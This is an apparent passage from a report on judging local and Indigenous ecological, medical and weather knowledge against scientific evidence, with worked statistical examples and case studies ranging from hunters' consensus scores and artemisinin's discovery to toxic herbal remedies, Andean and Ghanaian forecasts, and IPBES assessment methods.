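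agreement between A and B, without luck = *a* × *b*

With three hunters there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose A and B agree on 48% of the questions after the correction, A and C on 56%, and B and C on 42%. Then A must know 80% of the answers, B 60% and C 70%. For larger groups, a computer uses the whole table of agreements to estimate how much each person knows, and then gives more weight to the answers of those who score highest.

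Braga-Pereira, Mayor and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting animal abundance through local ecological knowledge*, applied the method to 323 Amazonian interviews about 101 species. The average score in a village was 0.76, and about 80% of people scored above 0.6. People agreed most about animals that are easy to notice or often hunted, and least about the jaguarundi, a small wild cat, and the crab-eating raccoon. The researchers conclude that interviews can be validated by consensus instead of by comparison with surveys.

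That conclusion goes too far, because the equations work only if people agree only because they know the truth. Three hunters who repeated the same false story would produce the same figures as three who were right. The study's results suggest that people share stories. Agreement was higher in small villages, which the researchers attributed to news reaching a larger share of residents. People with little hunting experience scored as well as veterans, possibly because villagers talk so much about hunting. Some of the agreement may therefore be repetition, as with Goldman's blind followers.

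Scoring people by consensus can also underrate those who know most. Among 25 hunters in the Bolivian Amazon, the most expert hunters got low scores because they sometimes disagreed with each other about which animals were common.

If villagers give very different answers about raccoons, some of them must be wrong, and an advisor should not rely on any single answer. Strong agreement shows that a report is the village's usual view, but not that it is accurate.

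Asking people separately helps, and the method requires it. Zayonc and Coomes suggest group discussions, because households that had seen tapirs could correct those that had not. But in a group, people may keep an unpopular opinion to themselves, like the elder in Clyde River who thought polar bears were declining. An interviewer could get most of both benefits by asking people separately before bringing them together.

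### Pooling what fishers know

Consensus analysis favours people who give similar answers, but an average can benefit from people who disagree. If several people estimate the same number, the following is always true:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the individuals − variance of their estimates

Suppose a lake holds 800 pike, and three anglers estimate 400, 700 and 1,000. Their average is 700, which is off by only 100, although two of the estimates are off by 200 or more. Three other anglers estimate 400, 450 and 500. Their average is 450, which is off by 350. The second group would look more trustworthy to anyone who did not know the true number, because its estimates agree more closely. But all three are too low, so averaging them cannot remove the error.

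Payam Aminpour and colleagues applied this idea to beliefs about causes in *Wisdom of stakeholder crowds in complex social–ecological systems* (2020). They asked people involved in pike fishing in Germany to draw their mental models of how the fishery works. Each person drew boxes for things such as pike, anglers and fish stocking, joined them with arrows, and gave every arrow a strength, which was negative if the first thing reduces the second. The researchers averaged the strengths to get one diagram for the whole crowd and compared it with scientists' understanding of the fishery.

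The average from a mixed crowd of stakeholders came close to the scientists' view and did better than averages from a single type of stakeholder. But a larger crowd could do worse than a smaller one. When the researchers averaged within each type first and then averaged those results, larger crowds did better than smaller ones.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose stocking a lake raises the number of wild pike only slightly, with a true effect strength of 0.2. Eighty anglers put it at 0.7 on average, ten club managers at 0.2, and ten conservation workers at −0.1. The plain average of all 100 people is 0.57, and adding more anglers with similar views would move it closer to 0.7. Averaging the three groups' averages gives 0.27, which is closer to the true value because the anglers and conservation workers err in opposite directions. If the anglers had been right and the other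 two groups wrong, giving each group equal weight would have made the answer worse.

In *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems* (2021), Aminpour and colleagues pooled similar diagrams from commercial fishers, recreational fishers and managers of the striped bass fishery in Massachusetts. Diagrams pooled across mixed groups captured complicated causes, such as feedback, better than diagrams pooled within a single group.

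Both studies used the scientists' understanding as the standard, so they could not have detected anything the crowd knew that the scientists did not. They also concern the kind of causal question the murre hunters got wrong. Interviewing more of those hunters would not have helped, but adding someone who had counted the kill across the region might have.

### Putting both kinds of evidence into one model

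Researchers can also combine local reports and survey data in a single calculation, for example by treating the reports as a prior belief that the survey then updates. *Wildlife science inclusive of local priorities and knowledge co-production* (Stern, 2022) describes an Australian study of rock-wallabies that did this. Nine people with experience of the animals and their conservation estimated how likely wallabies were to live at sites with various features. The researchers turned these estimates into prior probabilities for a statistical model and added field data. The combined model fitted the data better than one without the experts' priors.

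The hardest step is deciding how much weight to give the prior. Suppose rangers think that wallabies live on 60% of rocky slopes, and the researcher gives this opinion the same weight as a survey that found wallabies on six of ten slopes. A new survey then finds wallabies on four of 20 slopes. The combined estimate is ten out of 30, or 33%, compared with 20% from the new survey alone. If the new survey had found wallabies on 40 of 200 slopes, the combined estimate would be 22%, because the rangers' opinion has less influence when there are more data. The result also depends on the weight the researcher chose. If the rangers' opinion had counted as 50 slopes instead of ten, the combined estimate with the 20-slope survey would have been 49%.

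The other way is to treat a local report as a detection, like a photograph, with its own error rates. Ecologists use occupancy models to estimate how often a survey misses an animal that is there. In van Vliet and colleagues' study, the share of cameras that photographed a species ranged from 2% to 31%, depending on the species, but the occupancy model estimated that species used 5% to 50% of the sites. A model that includes hunters' reports also needs a rate for false reports, in which hunters report a species that isn't there.

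Suppose a species is as likely as not to live near a village. If it does, the villagers will report it 90% of the time, and cameras will photograph it 30% of the time. Cameras never photograph an animal that isn't there. If the cameras record nothing, the chance that the species is present depends heavily on how often villagers report absent animals:

| Chance that villagers report an absent species | Species present, if they report it | Species present, if they do not |
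|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93% | 7% |
| 20% | 76% | 8% |
| 60% | 51% | 15% |

In the first row, the villagers' reports are almost conclusive. In the last row, a positive report does little more than offset the cameras' failure to detect anything, and only a negative report is strong evidence.

Researchers can estimate these rates if they have some sites where the truth is known, or several independent reports from each site. If the reports are not independent, the model will count one story as many detections, and its estimates will be overconfident. Good data on detection are also expensive. *Integrating local knowledge into wildlife population monitoring*, an Oxford thesis on animals that people hunt for meat, found that detecting a trend is often prohibitively expensive once a study allows for missed animals.

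### The Martu maps of the bilby

The greater bilby is a threatened burrowing marsupial. In *Including indigenous knowledge in species distribution modeling for increased ecological insights*, Anja Skroblin and colleagues worked with Martu, Aboriginal people whose country is in the deserts of Western Australia, to predict where bilbies live. Martu marked on maps where bilbies occurred. The researchers picked random points inside the marked areas and entered them into Maxent, a program that compares places where an animal occurs with the surrounding landscape and scores how suitable each place is for it. They mapped the scores, then made a second map from surveys of bilby tracks and a third from both sources.

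The map from Martu knowledge showed a wider range than the map from tracks. Stern reports that the survey map scored higher than the other two on a standard measure of accuracy, the chance that a map rates a place with bilbies above a place picked at random. The survey map was not necessarily closer to the truth, because Stern notes that it may have fitted its own data too closely. The measure also tends to favour maps of narrow ranges, because when a range is wide, many of the random places are suitable too. A random point inside a marked area might also fall on ground where no bilby has ever lived, which would make the Martu map look less accurate than the knowledge behind it.

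The two maps may also have covered different periods. Tracks show where bilbies have been in the last few days, while Martu could remember places over many years. Bilbies might have left the places that appeared only on the Martu map, and Martu did report declines. Comparing the maps could reveal such a decline, but merging them would hide it, so an advisor with two such maps should ask what period each covers before averaging them. Both sources were also biased towards places people visit, which the researchers tried to correct for by including access in the models.

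### How 49 studies handled error

Stern reviewed 49 studies, including the bilby study, that used the knowledge of local people or other experts in numerical analyses of land animals. Stern writes that most of them dealt with bias or uncertainty in some way, but in the detailed account names only 20 that tried to reduce bias and nine that built uncertainty into their analysis.

Some of the methods are simple enough for an advisor to imitate. Some interviewers hid which species they were interested in, phrased questions neutrally, spoke to people alone, or repeated a question at the end and dropped inconsistent answers. Others first checked whether people could identify the animal. When analyzing the answers, researchers gave more weight to people with higher reliability scores or adjusted for each person's tendency to give high or low answers.

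Only 24 of the 49 studies compared their results with another source of information. Three asked the people who had supplied the knowledge whether the researchers had understood it properly, which is an easy way to catch interviewing mistakes.

The comparisons had mixed results. A map of caribou habitat based on interviews with eight Indigenous hunters, gatherers and elders agreed well with one based on radio collars. In other studies, the two kinds of map had little in common, or predictions got worse as researchers added more expert opinion. Stern did not average the results, partly because many studies had not measured their accuracy. An average would also have been hard to interpret, because 15 of the studies drew on academics and only six on people described as Indigenous. A newer review by Hernandez Velez, Jackson and Krause (2026), *Indigenous and local knowledge inclusion in forest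 fauna research*, covers 62 articles on tropical forest animals, but it examines how researchers engage with Indigenous and local people and their knowledge.

One of the least successful attempts involved a panel of three experts and 16 Australian species. Models built only from the experts' rules predicted significantly worse than models that relied more on survey data. The researchers concluded that experts should adjust a statistical model only when it is badly wrong or when there are too few data to build one. The rocky slopes example suggests the same, since the rangers' opinion changed the estimate a lot after 20 slopes and hardly at all after 200.

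## Tests of traditional medicines and weather forecasts

When villagers and wildlife surveyors disagree, often no third source can show which of them is wrong. Tests of traditional medicines and weather forecasts can be more decisive, because a blood test can show whether a patient still has parasites and a rain gauge can show whether it rained.

### From a fever recipe to a malaria drug

Artemisinin, the basis of today's standard malaria treatments, comes from sweet wormwood (*Artemisia annua*), which Chinese herbalists call qinghao. *Artemisinin Antimalarials* recounts that Ho Chi Minh asked China for new treatments in May 1967, during the Vietnam War, because malaria was killing so many North Vietnamese. The chemist Tu Youyou led one of the Chinese research groups that took up the search.

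*Discovery of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu)* (Liao, 2009) reports that Tu's group went through more than 2,000 herbal preparations, picked out 640 recipes that might work against malaria, and tested more than 380 extracts from about 200 herbs on infected rodents. Qinghao showed some effect, but Tu found the result "inconsistent and not reproducible" (quoted in *What is a related work?*). Tu went back to the old texts and found a recipe by the fourth-century physician Ge Hong, who told patients to soak a handful of qinghao in water, wring out the juice and drink it all. Herbalists usually boil their herbs, so the recipe made Tu suspect that heat was destroying the active ingredient. The group switched to cold extraction with ether. *The Biosynthesis of Artemisinin (Qinghaosu) and the Phytochemistry of Artemisia annua L* reports that these extracts worked in mice where hot-water extracts had failed,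 and that the Chinese scientists isolated artemisinin in 1972.

Tu and two colleagues took the extract themselves before giving it to patients that year. Large trials came much later. The SEAQUAMAT research group published one in 2005, in which 1,461 people with severe malaria in four Asian countries received either quinine or artesunate, a drug made from artemisinin. In the quinine group, 22% died, compared with 15% in the artesunate group.

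The old recipes were a good place to look for a drug. Suppose that one plant in 2,000 contains a compound good enough to treat malaria, and that one of the 200 herbs Tu's group tested did. A herb the herbalists recommended was then about ten times as likely to contain one as a random plant, but it still had a 99.5% chance of failing. The real proportion may have been somewhat higher, because qinghao itself nearly failed the screening and the group could have missed others. *Discovery of drugs to combat covid-19 inspired by traditional Chinese medicine* notes that Chinese scientists had also found an active compound in another old malaria remedy, *changshan*, in the 1940s. That compound makes people vomit too much to be a good drug.

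Ge Hong's own recipe probably does not cure malaria. Wright, Linley and colleagues followed it using plants they had grown in England, as they report in *Ancient Chinese Methods Are Remarkably Effective for the Preparation of Artemisinin-Rich Extracts* (2010). They also pounded the fresh herb, a method from later texts, and made the tea that people drink today.

| Preparation | Artemisinin per litre | Amount an adult would need each day | Effect in infected mice |
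|---|---|---|---|
| Tea from dried leaves | 14.5 mg | About 7 litres | Not tested |
| Juice wrung out after 12 hours' soaking | 72.6 mg | About 1.4 litres | None |
| Juice from pounded leaves | 293 mg | About a third of a litre | 95% fewer parasites after two doses |

The mice could swallow only a little liquid, so the result in mice does not rule out an effect in a person who drinks much more. But wringing 150 g of the herb produced only 3.6 mg of artemisinin. A daily dose of 100 mg would take about 4 kg of fresh plants, or 2 kg if the patient also drank the soaking water. That is far more than a handful, even though Wright and colleagues used a variety grown for its high artemisinin content.

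Tu's reading of the recipe may also have been partly wrong. The tea drew out 54% of the artemisinin in the leaves, so pouring boiling water on them evidently does not destroy most of it, although longer boiling might. Ether probably helped mainly because artemisinin dissolves well in it but barely dissolves in water.

In small studies of qinghao tea, adults with malaria recovered quickly, but in the studies that followed them for longer, the disease often came back because some parasites had survived. A healer who saw only the recovery would think the tea had cured them. Wright and colleagues advise against treating malaria with qinghao preparations, partly because incomplete treatment could breed resistant parasites. The herb's success against malaria is also little evidence that it works for its other traditional uses, which include treating haemorrhoids, lice and convulsions.

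### When distant peoples choose related plants

Chinese physicians read and copied one another for centuries, so agreement among their texts counts for less than agreement between peoples who had no contact. In *Phylogenies reveal predictive power of traditional medicine in bioprospecting* (2012), Haris Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues compared the medicinal plants of Nepal, New Zealand and the Cape of South Africa. The three regions share few species, so the researchers put the plants on a family tree. They found that people in different regions used closely related plants for the same kinds of illness more often than chance would explain. The parts of the tree where medicinal uses clustered also contained a larger share of plants with known biological activity than random samples did.

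A hypothetical example shows why independent discovery is strong evidence. Suppose the people in each of three regions use a tenth of all plant groups for stomach complaints. If they chose at random, all three peoples would use a given useless group one time in a thousand. If a group does help, and each people has an even chance of discovering this, all three will use it one time in eight. The likelihood ratio is 125, which would raise a group's chance of being useful from 2% to 72%. One people's choice has a likelihood ratio of 5, which would raise that chance from 2% to only 9%.

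The three peoples could still have made the same mistake, because related plants tend to look, smell and taste alike. If a shared belief that bitter plants are medicinal led all three to the same useless group 1% of the time, the ratio would fall from 125 to about 11. Laboratory tests help because they do not depend on beliefs about bitterness. *Antimicrobial Activity of Necklace Orchids is Phylogenetically Clustered*, for example, found that related orchids tended to share antimicrobial activity.

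The categories are also crude. Ernst, Saslis-Lagoudakis and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary prediction of medicinal properties in the genus Euphorbia L*, warn that sorting uses by body system, as researchers usually do, may limit what the family trees can predict. For example, a laxative and a treatment for diarrhoea would both count as digestive.

Even good evidence that a plant affects the body does not show that it does more good than harm. People in Africa, Asia, Europe and South America have made medicines from plants that contain aristolochic acid, mostly birthworts (*Aristolochia*). People used these medicines to treat snakebite, swelling and inflammation, according to *Aristolochic Acid-Induced Genotoxicity and Toxicogenomic Changes in Rodents*. The acid destroys the kidneys and causes cancer.

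### Remedies that poison slowly

According to *How Does Environmental and Occupational Exposure Contribute to Carcinogenesis*, people used birthworts for more than 2,000 years before doctors understood the danger. Earlier warnings included a report of poisoning in 1825 and tumours in laboratory rats and mice in the 1980s. In the early 1990s Belgian doctors noticed that women with failing kidneys had taken the same slimming pills, which contained Chinese herbs. *Systematic Overview of Aristolochic Acids* explains that a birthwort had been used in the pills by mistake in place of another herb. Doctors identified about 100 cases in Belgium, and half of those patients needed a transplant or dialysis, according to *Contribution of biotransformation enzymes to the development of renal injury*. Surgeons removed the kidneys of some of the worst affected, and more than 40% of these patients had cancer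 of the urinary tract.

A mix-up caused the Belgian poisonings, so they do not necessarily discredit a traditional recipe, but a mix-up does not explain the harm in Taiwan. *Latency period of aristolochic acid-induced upper urinary tract urothelial carcinoma* reports that at least 39% of people there took herbal products containing aristolochic acid between 1997 and 2003. Insurance records showed that people who took more of these products were more likely to develop urinary cancer and kidney failure. Researchers also found traces of the acid bound to DNA in patients' kidneys, where it can remain for decades. Herbalists evidently did not know of the danger. *Increased Mortality Risk for Cancers of the Kidney and Other Urinary Organs* reports that Chinese herbalists in Taiwan died of these cancers unusually often, although they smoked less than other workers.

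Healers could hardly have noticed the harm, because it appears too late and too rarely. Suppose a herb gives one user in 200 a cancer within twenty years, and one person in 1,000 would get that cancer anyway. A healer with 300 patients should expect 1.8 cases over the twenty years instead of 0.3, and has a 46% chance of seeing at most one. The healer would also have to remember who took which herb two decades earlier. Among 300,000 users in an insurance database, researchers would expect 1,800 cases instead of 300.

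Clinical trials can miss such harm too. If none of the 300 patients in a trial suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, and few trials last long enough to detect a slow cancer. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports on new drugs after approving them. Herbal products are often sold without such follow-up.

Toxic metals in Ayurvedic (traditional Indian) medicines are a similar problem. Robert Saper and colleagues (2008) bought 193 products online and found lead, mercury or arsenic in 20.7% of them. A table in *Toxic Element Contamination of Natural Health Products and Pharmaceutical Preparations* lists nearly the same rates for American-made products (21.7%) and Indian-made ones (19.5%).

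Practitioners of rasa shastra, a branch of Ayurveda, add some of these metals on purpose, including mercury, as *Determination of Mercury in Ayurvedic Dietary Supplements That Are Not Rasa Shastra* explains. Saper and colleagues found metals in 40.6% of rasa shastra products, but also in 17.1% of the other products, so avoiding rasa shastra does not remove the risk.

Rates from different surveys are hard to compare because researchers sampled different products and used different thresholds. Martena and colleagues (2010) detected metals in 64% of 292 Ayurvedic and Chinese preparations but judged only 20% likely to exceed safety limits. Koh and Woo (2000) found that 2% of 2,040 Chinese medicines exceeded legal limits. How much metal the body absorbs also depends on the metal's chemical form, which a measurement of total metal content does not show.

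Chronic metal poisoning is easy to mistake for something else. *Lead Poisoning and Anemia Associated with Use of Ayurvedic Medications* (Meiman, Thiboldeaux and Anderson, 2015) describes a 64-year-old woman in Wisconsin who had become tired and short of breath over several weeks. Her blood contained 85.8 micrograms of lead per decilitre, more than four times the level at which the state must investigate. Without the blood test, she might have taken more of the Ayurvedic medicine to treat her tiredness.

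### Why dim stars can mean a dry summer

Farmers find out only once a year whether a seasonal forecast was right. The Quechua and Aymara farmers who look at the Pleiades before dawn in late June expect good rains if the stars are big and bright. If the stars are dim, they expect late, sparse rain and postpone planting potatoes by several weeks. In *Forecasting Andean rainfall and crop yield from the influence of El Nino* (2000), the anthropologist Benjamin Orlove and the climate scientists John Chiang and Mark Cane proposed a physical reason why this might work. They gave a fuller account in *Etnoclimatología de los Andes* (2004).

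In El Niño years, the surface of the eastern tropical Pacific becomes unusually warm. More thin cirrus cloud then forms over the Andes, more than 10 km up, for reasons that scientists did not yet understand. People can't see this cloud from the ground, but it can dim the Pleiades by a factor of 1.1 to 2.5, because the cluster is low in the sky in June and its light crosses a lot of air. The faintest stars disappear, which makes the cluster look smaller. El Niño also causes the poor rains that follow, because it makes the high-level winds blow more often from the west the next summer, which keeps moist Amazonian air away from the mountains. The high cloud lasts longer than ordinary weather, so a single night's observation can be enough for a forecast.

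NASA's *Stars, Clouds, Crops* reports that the researchers rejected air turbulence and dust before reaching this explanation. Trying several explanations makes it more likely that one will fit by chance, but satellite measurements supported the link between El Niño and high cloud, and later work by other scientists strengthened the evidence for the link between El Niño and Andean rain.

Orlove, Chiang and Cane put the method's accuracy at about 65%, compared with 55–60% for scientific forecasts made equally far ahead. They did not get this figure by checking farmers' forecasts. They calculated it from a correlation of −0.3 between high cloud in June and rain in the following season. The 65% matches a common shortcut:

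accuracy = 50% + half the correlation

The shortcut works if cloud and rain each have only two values, such as "high" and "low", that are equally common. If both follow bell curves and the farmer only predicts whether rain will be above or below the median, a correlation of that size gives an accuracy of about 60%. Forecasts from the Pleiades would then be about as accurate as the best scientific forecasts of the time, which is still impressive for a method that dates back to at least 1600.

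The researchers found only five recorded Pleiades forecasts with known outcomes, and all five were right. Someone guessing between good and bad years would get all five right about 3% of the time, but five forecasts are too few to tell a method that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

### Scoring rain forecasts in Ghana

Daily forecasts can be tested much faster. For *Best of Both Worlds*, Nyadzi (2020) worked with 12 farmers in northern Ghana whose communities considered them good forecasters. At 6 a.m. each day for 214 days in 2017, each farmer predicted on a phone app whether it would rain in the next 24 hours and chose pictures of the signs behind the prediction, such as ants, clouds and frogs. The farmers also measured the rain with gauges made from plastic bottles.

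Forecasters need more than one number to score such predictions:

hit rate = rainy days predicted as rainy ÷ all rainy days

false-alarm rate = dry days predicted as rainy ÷ all dry days

Hanssen–Kuipers score = hit rate − false-alarm rate

Suppose it rains on 20 days out of 100, and a forecaster predicts rain on 12 of those days and on 16 of the 80 dry ones. The hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 20%. The Hanssen–Kuipers score is the difference between them, 0.40. A perfect forecaster scores 1, and one who always predicts rain scores 0. Dividing the hit rate by the false-alarm rate gives the likelihood ratio, here 3, so a forecast of rain raises the chance of rain from 20% to 43%. The percentage of forecasts that are correct can be misleading. Farmers in Nyadzi's study recorded rain on only 22 to 49 of the 214 days, so someone who always predicted a dry day would have been right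 at least 77% of the time.

On average, the farmers predicted 30% of the rainy days and the Ghana Meteorological Agency predicted 34%. Individual farmers ranged from 16% to 61%. Nyadzi concludes that the two had similar skill, but a hit rate alone can't show that either had much skill. *DROP app* (2025) reports that local forecasters in northern Ghana predicted at least 70% of rain events, which may be because they were better or because they predicted rain more often.

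Nyadzi's figures for the days when farmer and agency agreed are discouraging. On average, they both predicted rain on 18 days, and it rained on three of them, or 17%. They both predicted a dry day 112 times, and it rained on 12 of those days, or 11%. Agreement between two skilful and independent forecasters should have made a bigger difference. The farmers also often missed rain when they were surest. One farmer explained that even when the signs were very clear, the rain could fall on the next village. That is quite possible, since the season's total rainfall ranged from 492 mm to 1,563 mm among the 12 communities.

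Signs did better on Ghana's coast. Gbangou, van Slobbe and colleagues (2021), in *Harnessing Local Forecasting Knowledge on Weather and Climate in Ghana*, had 22 farmers in Ada East district record the signs they saw over 105 days in 2019, then turned the signs into forecasts. A halo around the sun scored 0.56, against 0.50 for the agency and 0.59 for a commercial forecast, though the researchers warn that the commercial one would probably do worse in real time. Single signs averaged only 0.22. All eight common signs combined scored 0.80, but farmers seldom saw many of them on the same day.

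The halo's score is probably a little too high, because it was the best of eight signs in one season. Farmers are not always good judges of which sign is best. Those in Nyadzi's study counted earthworms, clouds and ducks among their most reliable signs, but butterflies and mosquitoes did better in the app records.

### Merging the two forecasts

Nyadzi also merged the farmers' forecasts with the agency's into a single probability, using their daily hit rates as weights:

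merged chance = (0.30 × farmers' chance + 0.34 × agency's chance) ÷ 0.64

The farmers' probability for an outcome is the share of them who predicted it. Before the 2017 season, seven of the 12 farmers, or 58%, expected near-normal rainfall. The agency put the probability at 35%, so the merged probability was (0.30 × 58 + 0.34 × 35) ÷ 0.64, or 45.8%.

| Rainfall in the 2017 season | Farmers | Agency | Merged |
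|---|---|---|---|
| Above normal | 33% | 40% | 36.7% |
| Near normal | 58% | 35% | 45.8% |
| Below normal | 9% | 25% | 17.5% |

Rainfall was near normal, which the merged forecast had favoured and the agency's had not. The merged forecast was right again in 2018, but the farmers' own forecast was right both times and gave the correct outcome a higher chance. Two seasons are far too few to tell which forecast is better.

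The share of farmers who expect something is also not a calibrated probability. If all 12 had heard the same rumour, the formula would treat their prediction as certain. And because the two weights are nearly equal, the method is close to a plain average, which never falls outside the range of the two forecasts. If early rains come in 40% of years and two independent, calibrated forecasters each give them a 70% chance this year, Bayes' rule gives 89%, while an average gives 70%. Averaging is safer if the forecasters share information, which they may, since most of the 108 farmers Nyadzi surveyed said they already compared both forecasts. Nearly all the farmers liked the idea of a merged forecast, but 99% would use it only if it proved reliable.

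Gbangou and colleagues suggest switching between forecasts instead of averaging them. Farmers would use the agency's forecast when they see one or two signs, their own when they see more than three, and either when they see exactly three. The researchers derived this rule from the same season's data they used to score the signs, so it needs a test in another season.

A more recent approach is to have a computer learn from past cases how to combine the forecasts. Sutanto, Bosdijk and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Climate Services Through Hybrid Precipitation Forecasts That Integrate Indigenous Knowledge*, did this in northern Ghana and checked the results against four rain gauges. The combined forecast had a Hanssen–Kuipers score of 0.79, compared with 0.50 for the scientific forecast and 0.37 for the local one. Although the local forecast scored lower than the scientific one, it evidently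 contained information that the scientific one lacked. This is the best evidence so far that combining the two is worthwhile, but a program this flexible can also learn patterns that occur only in a particular season. Scores from several later years would show how much of the gain is real.

### What trials leave out, and who pays for them

A controlled trial can show whether a defined treatment changes a defined outcome in the people who took part. Many traditional practices are hard to reduce to a defined treatment and outcome. Old recipes usually combined qinghao with other herbs, which might have made it more effective, so a trial of qinghao alone would not test those recipes. Testing every combination of five ingredients would take 32 versions. Researchers can instead compare the whole treatment with ordinary care, and can even let the healer adjust it for each patient. That would show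 whether the treatment helps but not which parts matter.

Results may not carry over to other places or people. Wright and colleagues got about half as much artemisinin from an ordinary variety of wormwood as from a high-yielding one. The patients in the tea studies were adults who probably had some immunity to malaria, so the tea might work much less well in small children. Gbangou and colleagues say their scores for weather signs would not easily transfer to other regions, where the same signs may be missing or mean something else.

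Tests also need funding. A drug company can patent a new compound, but it has little reason to spend millions on a trial of a herb that anyone can grow. Artemisinin was tested because a government wanted a malaria drug in wartime. Dutch public and university funds paid for much of the work in Ghana, and Nyadzi explains that the project was only long enough for one year of daily forecasts.

The World Health Organization's member states adopted its *Global Traditional Medicine Strategy 2025–2034* in May 2025. It calls for stronger evidence, better regulation, and a place in health services for treatments that prove safe and effective. Trials still need funding, though, and the governments most willing to provide it may favour a particular result. India, which promotes Ayurveda, has pledged $250 million towards the WHO's centre for traditional medicine in Gujarat.

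Few remedies get a proper trial, so an advisor should not treat the lack of one as evidence that a remedy fails. Suppose researchers test 5% of the remedies that work and 4% of those that don't. The likelihood ratio for "no trial exists" is then 0.95 ÷ 0.96, or 0.99, so finding no trial barely changes the probability that a remedy works. For most remedies, that probability was low to begin with.

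## How environmental assessments combine kinds of evidence

Few local claims about plants and animals will ever be properly tested, but governments still have to decide how many bears people may hunt and which forests to protect. They ask panels of experts to assess whatever evidence exists. The panels compare what others have found, without doing fieldwork of their own, and tell governments what the evidence supports and how sure they are, which is much the same job as an AI advisor's.

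### How IPBES gathers Indigenous and local knowledge

The biodiversity panel IPBES has had a formal approach to indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) since 2017, and a task force with its own staff helps carry it out. Peter Bates, one of the staff, explained the methods in February 2026 at a workshop of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), and the workshop report summarises his talk (IPCC, 2026).

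The authors first draw up questions about Indigenous and local knowledge for each chapter, and IPBES holds dialogue workshops with Indigenous peoples and local communities before and during the assessment. The questions affect what the authors can find. For example, if they ask only whether wild bees are declining, honey gatherers might say that the bees are as common as ever, and the authors could miss that the bees now arrive after the main trees have flowered.

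The authors then search the scientific literature, along with community reports, videos, art and poetry, and IPBES publishes an online call for contributions. A liaison group of authors keeps track of ILK across the assessment. Chapter authors can also invite contributing authors to write a passage or a box on a subject they know well. Outside experts and governments review the drafts, and IPBES encourages ILK holders to take part. Finally, government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

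Authors attach a confidence term to each main finding. The term depends on how much good evidence there is and how far it agrees:

| | Low agreement | High agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Much good evidence | Unresolved | Well established |
| Little or weak evidence | Inconclusive | Established but incomplete |

These terms suit evidence that comes as separate studies. If forty villages have each noticed the same change but nobody has written it down, the authors may have nothing to count. "Unresolved" does not mean the two sides are equally likely to be right.

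### What the Global Assessment did

The IPBES Global Assessment of 2019 was the first worldwide assessment to work systematically with Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK). Pamela McElwee and colleagues, who took part, reviewed the experience in *Working with Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) in large-scale ecological assessments* (2020). For the assessment, they set questions about ILK, reviewed literature, called for contributions online and met Indigenous peoples and local communities.

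The assessment reported that 72% of the indicators developed by Indigenous peoples and local communities showed nature getting worse. Satellites could not have supplied this figure. Such indicators might include how fat the game is or how far people walk to find a medicinal plant. The figure is evidence of widespread decline, but the indicators were not a random sample. People may pay more attention to things that are disappearing, and researchers may be more likely to write about them. If only half of all such indicators were really getting worse, the published share would still be 72% if worsening ones were 2.6 times as likely to be published.

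In *How ecological assessments can benefit from engagement with Indigenous and local knowledge* (The Applied Ecologist, 2020), McElwee and colleagues conclude that an assessment needs a deliberate framework for Indigenous and local knowledge (ILK) from the start, as well as extra money and time. The knowledge gaps listed in the Global Assessment include scenarios that draw on ILK. The assessment could therefore use ILK more easily to describe past changes than to compare possible futures.

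Bates said that few members of Indigenous peoples or local communities apply to be authors, partly because IPBES works mainly in English and within scientific frameworks, and because they lack funding. IPBES also lists representing different groups within a community as a difficulty for its assessment of invasive species. Although IPBES invites many kinds of knowledge, most of the evidence in its assessment of how people value nature was academic literature in English from Western Europe, Canada and the United States, according to *Geographic and epistemic pluralism in the sources of evidence*.

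Knowledge holders can also supply evidence without having a say in the conclusions. SwedBio's *Synthesise while acknowledging diverging evidence* reports that indigenous and local knowledge contributed to the IPBES assessment of pollinators, but its holders did not help write the summary. When some of them later discussed the summary, they found several of its messages useful, for example in defending rotational farming at Hin Lad Nai in Thailand, but thought the messages would have read differently if knowledge holders had helped write them.

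*Biodiversity Governance*, a critique from 2015, expresses doubt that a global assessment can include many Indigenous groups in a way that serves their goals, because their knowledge is mostly useful for local problems and IPBES is a formal, diplomatic body. The objection is strong where the knowledge is valuable for its detail. A warning that one hillside slips after heavy rain is useful to the people who live below it, but that detail would be left out of a summary of the world's mountains. The objection is weaker against using ILK to choose questions or to notice that the same change is happening in many places. Bates says the second global assessment will have a separate chapter on ILK. Work on that assessment had started by May 2026.

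### The multiple evidence base

IPBES's methods draw a good deal on the multiple evidence base, an approach that Tengö, Brondizio and colleagues proposed in *Connecting Diverse Knowledge Systems for Enhanced Ecosystem Governance* (2014). It is meant to bring kinds of knowledge together without using one to judge the others. Tengö and colleagues contrast it with "integration", in which people take a claim from one system and check it by the standards of another, as in a laboratory trial of traditional fishing poisons as a way to control invasive fish. They accept that such a trial can be respectful and useful, but they don't think every local claim should have to pass one.

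Under the multiple evidence base approach, scientists and knowledge holders first agree on the problem and the goals. Each group then contributes knowledge it has checked by its own methods. Scientists might use sampling plans and repeated measurements, while a community might rely on practical trials, the memory of past events and elders who question one another. Finally, everyone examines where the combined evidence agrees, where it conflicts and what remains unknown.

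Local checks can catch mistakes that an outsider would miss. An elder may know that a hunter was describing a different lake with the same name, or that he has not visited the place for years. But passing a check is stronger evidence when the check rejects more false claims. Suppose a group of elders would approve 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 3. If they would approve 80% of false claims, perhaps because it is rude to object, the ratio is only about 1.1. The same calculation applies to a journal's reviewers. To estimate these rates, somebody has to use evidence from outside the group to check whether approved claims turned out to be true.

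Tengö and colleagues list seven studies that took a parallel approach of this kind. In most, the sources filled each other's gaps. Inuit in Nunavut, for example, could add information about what Arctic foxes eat in winter and how far they range. In a study of fish off British Columbia, fishers, managers and scientists never contradicted one another. These studies show why it helps to ask more than one group, but they give little guidance on what to do when the groups disagree.

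### When the evidence flatly disagrees

Tengö and colleagues say that an assessment should not neglect or conceal conflicting evidence, and that some of it will remain incompatible. SwedBio adds that ignoring differences for the sake of consensus will probably favour whoever already has more power. Canada's Polar Bear Technical Committee follows this advice when it publishes Indigenous and scientific assessments side by side.

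Many such contradictions shrink when people examine them together. *Creating Synergies between Citizen Science and Indigenous and Local Knowledge* describes a stage in which each side explains its knowledge in terms the other can understand, before they decide where their evidence agrees or conflicts. In the dispute over polar bears, for example, the two sides would first check that they mean the same area and years. Tengö and colleagues also warn that some disputes over evidence are really about policy. A hunter and an official might agree about the bears but disagree about who should control the hunt.

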